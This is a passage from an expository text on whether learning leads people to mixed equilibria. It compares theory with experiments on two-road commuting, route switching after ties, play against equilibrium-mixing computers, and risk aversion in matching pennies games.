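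Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove a much more general negative result in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*. In any game with finitely many players and options, only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting under continuous-time rules of this family. The proof follows a small cloud of possible starting points, each a list of the players' accumulated payoffs. Learning moves and stretches the cloud but never changes its volume, because the payoffs of a player's options don't depend on that player's own probabilities. An attracting equilibrium in which players use all their options would have to shrink the cloud to a point. A further argument covers equilibria in which players use only some of their options. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) finds the same division between strict and mixed equilibria when players have only partial information about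 their payoffs.

The convergence theorem for traffic is consistent with this, even though its equilibrium is mixed and attracts play from every starting point. Li and colleagues treat all drivers making the same trip as a continuum with one shared set of probabilities. When those probabilities shift toward road 1, road 1 gets slower for the same drivers, so the volume does shrink.

The result changes if each of 300 drivers keeps their own valuations and takes into account the delay that their own car adds. A driver who uses road 1 slightly more often than the others faces slightly less traffic there, because the other 299 use it less. Road 1 therefore looks a little better to that driver than to everyone else, and the difference in habits grows, doubling in about ten months at rh = 1. Road 1's total share stays close to a third throughout, but the drivers gradually stop mixing and move toward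 the strict equilibrium described earlier, with 100 always on road 1 and 200 always on road 2.

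## What people do in experiments and in the field

### Two roads in the laboratory

In a small group, a fixed assignment of drivers to roads is a strict equilibrium, so we might expect people who make the same trip every day to settle into one. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports twelve sessions, in each of which 18 students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. In each round, a student earned 40 minus their travel time. The students knew that the main road was faster if both roads carried the same number of people, but they didn't know the formulas.

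With 12 students on the main road and 6 on the side road, both roads take 30 units. A student who switched alone would take 32 on the main road or 33 on the side road, so nobody is indifferent about switching. The students' difficulty is settling which six take the side road, out of 18,564 possible groups.

On average, the students' choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly. The mean number of students on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where they learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also learned the time on the other road. The median was 6 in every session. But the number on the side road kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. When 8 students took the side road instead of 6, the trip took 36 units there and 26 on the main road.

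Selten and colleagues reject the explanation that the students were playing the symmetric mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each student takes the main road with probability 0.682, which puts 5.72 people on the side road on average. Selten and colleagues saw more people than that on the side road, and the equilibrium implies 72% more road changes than they saw.

Logit response can match the average number of students on the side road, but it predicts too many road changes. Suppose each of the other 17 students takes the side road a third of the time. A student then expects a trip of 32 units on the side road and 30.7 on the main road, including the delay they add themselves. With a logit sensitivity of 0.52 per unit, that student also takes the side road a third of the time, so an average of 6 of the 18 students take it. But if they all choose independently each round with those probabilities,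 an average of 8 change roads from one round to the next. In the experiment, an average of 4.8 changed roads with limited feedback and 4.3 with full feedback.

Differences in students' habits explain part of the shortfall in changes. If each student had their own fixed probability of taking the side road, the expected number of changes would be twice the variance of the number on that road, or about 6.4 and 5.6, still more than observed. So either students tended to stay on the road they had just used, or many of them reacted to the same news in the same way, which makes traffic fluctuate more for a given number of changes.

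There is some evidence of common reactions. Selten and colleagues classify 44% of the students as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to leave a road after a good trip, presumably because they expected the road to become crowded. The rest showed no strong tendency. In every session, the students who changed roads more often earned less.

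Selten and colleagues also simulated a learning rule in which the probability of a strategy is proportional to its accumulated payoff. The simulated players could choose either road, respond directly or respond contrarily. The researchers tried 12,100 combinations of starting values and kept the only one that put the simulations within the range of the real sessions on all six measures they compared. This fit modestly supports the idea that valuations are built up from experience, but it is partly a result of the search. The rule also differs from the cumulative logit model because it counts only the payoffs that players receive themselves.

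If the difficulty is deciding who takes which road, telling each driver which one to take should help. *Volatile Decision Dynamics* describes related experiments in which the equilibrium changed over time. People then changed roads more often and traffic fluctuated more, but recommendations to individual users almost fully offset both increases.

### What drivers do after a tie

The remedies make different predictions about what people do when two roads have just taken equally long. Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured this behavior in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*. They had 312 students at Tianjin University choose routes on eight road networks, in groups of 16 or 24. Most sessions lasted 75 to 110 rounds. After each round, the students saw the travel times on all routes, but weren't allowed to talk and didn't know how travel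 times depended on traffic.

The table covers the five networks with two roads. The percentages come from switching curves that Qi and colleagues fitted to the data, and the last column applies them to the equilibrium numbers.

| Equilibrium, roads 1 and 2 | Average, roads 1 and 2 | Users leaving road 1 after a tie | Users leaving road 2 after a tie | People leaving roads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
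| 8 and 8 | 8.0 and 8.0 | 32% | 32% | 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 11 and 5 | 10.9 and 5.1 | 17% | 33% | 1.9 and 1.7 |
| 11 and 5 | 10.9 and 5.1 | 19% | 40% | 2.1 and 2.0 |
| 10.8 and 5.2 | 10.6 and 5.4 | 24% | 46% | 2.6 and 2.4 |
| 10.8 and 5.2 | 10.6 and 5.4 | 23% | 43% | 2.5 and 2.3 |

(In the last two networks an exact tie would need a fraction of a person, so those percentages are interpolations.)

These results contradict Smith's assumption that nobody switches between equally fast roads. Between a sixth and nearly half of a road's users left it after a tie, and some left even when their road had been faster. The results also contradict logit response to the last round's travel times, under which half of each road's users would leave after a tie. In the second network, 5.5 people would then leave road 1 and 2.5 would leave road 2, so the next round would have about 8 on each.

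When the two roads took equally long, nearly equal numbers of people switched in each direction, so the unequal split persisted. This is partly to be expected, because switches in the two directions must balance in the long run if the average split is stable. But if people had followed a logit response to current travel times, the switches would have balanced only when the less popular road was noticeably slower.

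Imitation would produce this pattern, because the chance of meeting someone from the other road is proportional to its traffic. But these students couldn't ask each other anything. Accumulated valuations with some inertia would also produce it. Suppose half the students reconsider after each round and choose road 1 with probability 2/3. Then a sixth of those on road 1 and a third of those on road 2 switch, which is what happened in the second network.

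The students' weak reaction to any single round also suggests that earlier rounds influenced their choices. In the second network, road 2 was slower by an average of 1 unit, on trips of about 54 units. With the fitted sensitivities of 0.0175 and 0.029 per unit, a logit rule based only on the last round would need a gap of 26 to 43 units to produce the observed split. A long memory can explain the split with a much smaller gap, but it needn't be a running total. Someone who averages travel times over dozens of rounds also barely reacts to any one round, but can still respond strongly to a small, persistent gap.

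The students may also have liked road 1 for its own sake. Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by giving each road a constant attraction, which affects both how many of its users reconsider and what they then choose. They suggest that the attraction may come from risk aversion, because travel times varied more on road 2. In the second network, the standard deviation was 9.1 units on road 2 and 6.1 on road 1. If so, the roads weren't tied for the students. However, strong risk aversion should have left road 2 with less traffic than in equilibrium, and it had slightly more in all four unequal networks.

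Qi and colleagues' model also assumes that all travelers are alike. If some students preferred road 1 and others road 2, most students on each road would be there because they liked it, and fewer than half would switch roads after a tie. Such private tastes would support Harsanyi's remedy, but the average switching rates alone aren't enough to distinguish them from inertia.

*Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) describes traffic that, as in Bonn, kept oscillating and never settled. Some evidence also supports noisy response as a description of the totals. Qi and colleagues report that, in a laboratory experiment, Dixit and Denant-Boemont (2014) found stochastic user equilibrium better than ordinary user equilibrium at predicting both the average choices and their variance.

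### Habit on real commutes

People seem to change routes much less outside the laboratory. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) followed students' commutes in Singapore. About 94% of those who used the same means of transport every day of the study also took the same route every day. In the Bonn experiment, about a quarter of the students changed roads in each round.

This supports inertia as a description of established commuters, but it doesn't show that their routes are equally good. The researchers also grouped students who lived near each other and looked at the groups they could compare on at least two days. In close to half of these groups, the same student was the fastest every time. If all the commutes in a group took equally long apart from daily chance, the fastest student should change more often than that. Some students may therefore have stayed on slower routes out of habit, or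 because a slower trip was cheaper or more comfortable.

### An opponent that always plays the equilibrium mix

When a group fails to reach a mixed equilibrium, it is hard to tell whether the players lacked an incentive to stay there or learning led them away from it. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, separated these explanations by fixing one player's strategy. Sixty undergraduates each played one of two games for 200 rounds. They played in pairs for the first 23 rounds, and then, without their knowledge, each played against a computer that chose its options with the equilibrium probabilities.

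One of the games was a lopsided version of matching pennies.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

In equilibrium both players choose left with probability 2/3. The computer played these probabilities, so both options had an expected payoff of 2/3 for a person in the row role and −2/3 for a person in the column role. This is the situation Harsanyi described, with the other player certain to follow the equilibrium.

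In the other game, each player chose between a gamble (left), which paid 2 or nothing, and a safe option (right), which always paid 1. The equilibrium probabilities are one half, and the two options again have the same expected payoff. The table gives results for the last 100 rounds, with average shares calculated from the individual results.

| Game and role | Equilibrium share of left | Average share of left | People whose share differed significantly from equilibrium |
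|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, row | 67% | 59% | 6 of 15 |
| Matching pennies, column | 67% | 41% | 14 of 15 |
| Gamble or safe, row | 50% | 46% | 11 of 15 |
| Gamble or safe, column | 50% | 28% | 10 of 15 |

In total, 41 of the 60 people chose in proportions that the equilibrium doesn't predict. Their deviations didn't lower their own average payoffs, but would have mattered to a human opponent. If the row and column players had played each other without changing their behavior, left and right would no longer have been tied for either group. Against row players who choose left 59% of the time, a column player loses 0.59 on average from left and 0.81 from right, and so should always choose left. Against column players who choose left 41% of the time, a row player earns nearly three times as much on average from right as from left.

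Inability to learn is an unlikely explanation. Shachat and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments could generally exploit computers that used fixed mixtures other than the equilibrium one. So people do respond when they can gain by it, which was not possible here against the equilibrium mixture.

They didn't treat the tied options as interchangeable, though. In the first game, both groups favored the option that turned out well more often. Row players leaned towards left, which gave them something two times in three, over right, which paid twice as much but only one time in three. Column players leaned towards right, which cost them something only one time in three. In the second game, the column players' preference for the safe option looks like ordinary caution. Options with equal expected payoffs don't really tie for someone who dislikes risk, so these results allow for Harsanyi's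 small payoff differences even when the payoffs in the table are exactly equal.

Choices also came in streaks. Shachat and colleagues reject serial independence, the requirement that each choice be unaffected by earlier ones, for 26 of the 60 people, 22 of whom switched too rarely. To describe the streaks, they fitted a model in which people move between a few strategies: always left, always right, an even mix and, in the first game, the two-thirds equilibrium mix. In that game, they estimate that over the long run row players use the even mix 41% of the time and the equilibrium mix 32% of the time, compared with 54% and 10% for column players.

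Shachat and colleagues conclude that a mixed equilibrium isn't self-enforcing unless its probabilities are equal. This agrees with the principle that tied options should be equally likely, but the conclusion relies heavily on their model. In the game whose equilibrium is an even mix, 21 of 30 people departed significantly from that mix over the last 100 rounds. In matching pennies, the researchers also reject an even split for 8 of the 15 row players and 7 of the 15 column players.

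If people mix to keep their plans secret, those who regularly face skilled opponents should do it best. Laboratory studies of professionals have had mixed results. According to Shachat and colleagues, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) argued that equilibrium describes the general pattern of play even where statistical tests reject its exact predictions. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) and Wooders (2010) rejected hypotheses derived from equilibrium. A laboratory game may be a poor test of the secrecy argument, because professionals have had years to learn what gives them away in their own sport but perhaps an hour to learn it in the experiment.

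### Equilibria that learning should avoid

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) compared two mixed equilibria that give players the same weak incentives but differ in whether learning should lead players to them. They added a fourth option, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. Each version has only one equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. In one version, learning should lead players towards that equilibrium. In the other, it should lead them into a cycle like the one in Shapley's game, and they should stop choosing Dumb.

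People chose Dumb least often, and were furthest from equilibrium, when the equilibrium was unstable and payoffs were high. Harsanyi's argument can't explain this difference, because players lose nothing by deviating from either the stable or the unstable equilibrium. The difference supports the view that learning determines which mixed equilibria last. Since the effect was strongest with high payoffs, it may also depend on people having enough incentive to respond to small advantages.

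### Raising one player's prize

In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Ochs tested this in 1995 with three versions of matching pennies. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reanalyzes the results.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player's prize was 1, 4 or 9. In equilibrium the row player chooses up half the time whatever the prize, while the column player chooses right with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 respectively. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role but facing a randomly chosen opponent each round.

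When the prize was 1, people chose each option about half the time. With larger prizes, row players chose up more often, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. Logit response predicts this pattern, which economists call an own-payoff effect. A larger prize makes choosing up more attractive until column players choose right often enough to offset it. Noisy column players choose right that often only if row players choose up more than half the time.

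But logit response predicts too large an effect. Goeree and colleagues estimate an error size of 0.66 from Ochs's data, which corresponds to a sensitivity r of about 1.5. With that value, row players in the logit equilibrium choose up 73% of the time when the prize is 4 and 89% when it is 9, which are larger increases than those observed.

Logit response also predicts that play should get closer to the Nash equilibrium when all payoffs are scaled up by the same factor, since this has the same effect as a higher sensitivity. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, found little support for this prediction. A version of the theory that let sensitivity differ between people fitted the data significantly better. These results count more against a single fixed sensitivity than against noisy response in general, but a theory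 with a separate sensitivity for each person is also harder to refute.

Goeree and colleagues suspected that risk aversion was reducing the effect of large prizes, and designed a game to separate it from noise.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and left are fairly safe, while down and right are risky. For players who care only about expected payoffs, the equilibrium probabilities of up and right are both 0.53. Goeree and colleagues prove that noise alone can't bring the probability of right below one half. If it were below one half, down would have a higher expected payoff than up, so row players would choose up less than half the time. Right would then be the better option for column players, and they would choose it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

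Six groups of 10 to 12 people played this game for ten rounds each. Column players chose right 35% of the time, and right was the less popular option in all six groups. Row players chose up 47% of the time. At that frequency, a column player's expected payoff was 201 from right and 181 from left, so those who chose left gave up about a tenth of their expected payoff for the safer option.

Adding risk aversion to the logit equilibrium accounts for this well. Goeree and colleagues assume that people value an amount x at x raised to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ is 0 for someone indifferent to risk. They estimate ρ at 0.42 from Ochs's games, 0.44 from their own and 0.43 from those of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Someone with a ρ of 0.43 would value an even chance of 100 or nothing about as much as a certain 30. The people in Goeree and colleagues' experiment also made separate lottery choices, which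 gave a lower estimate of 0.31.

The close agreement is impressive, but the estimate for Ochs's games is puzzling because Ochs paid people in lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory makes risk aversion irrelevant. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this method of payment failed. The estimate may instead capture some other tendency to undervalue large prizes. Either way, actions whose payoffs appear to tie in an experimenter's table may not tie for the players, and if players choose one more often than another, that may reflect a preference instead of an error.

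### M equilibrium

One response to results like these is to make less precise predictions. Gui and Taşkesen describe M equilibrium, which Goeree and Louis proposed as a theory with minimal assumptions about behavior. It has no sensitivity parameter to estimate and doesn't specify how errors are distributed. It assumes that players choose an option more often when they expect a higher payoff from it. Players may be wrong about what others will do, as long as they still rank their own options correctly by expected payoff.

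The prediction is usually a range of behavior. On the two roads, road 1's share can be anywhere from 1/3, the Wardrop equilibrium, to 1/2, the same range as under regular quantal response equilibrium. A driver may think road 1 carries 40% of the traffic or 90%, since either belief makes road 2 look faster.

In Ochs's game with a prize of 9, M equilibrium allows any probability of up above one half, combined with any probability of right between 0.5 and 0.9. These ranges cover a fifth of all possible combinations. The theory therefore allows row players to choose up more often as their prize grows, but it doesn't predict how much more often. Gui and Taşkesen note that the ranges may be too permissive in some applications. For tied options, the theory allows the exact equilibrium proportions only as a boundary case and gives no reason why players would choose them.

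With payoffs in money, it rules out the results of the game with safe and risky options, because column players chose left more often even though right had the higher expected payoff. With ρ at 0.44, left becomes the better option for column players at the observed frequencies and down remains better for row players, and people in both roles chose the better option more than half the time.
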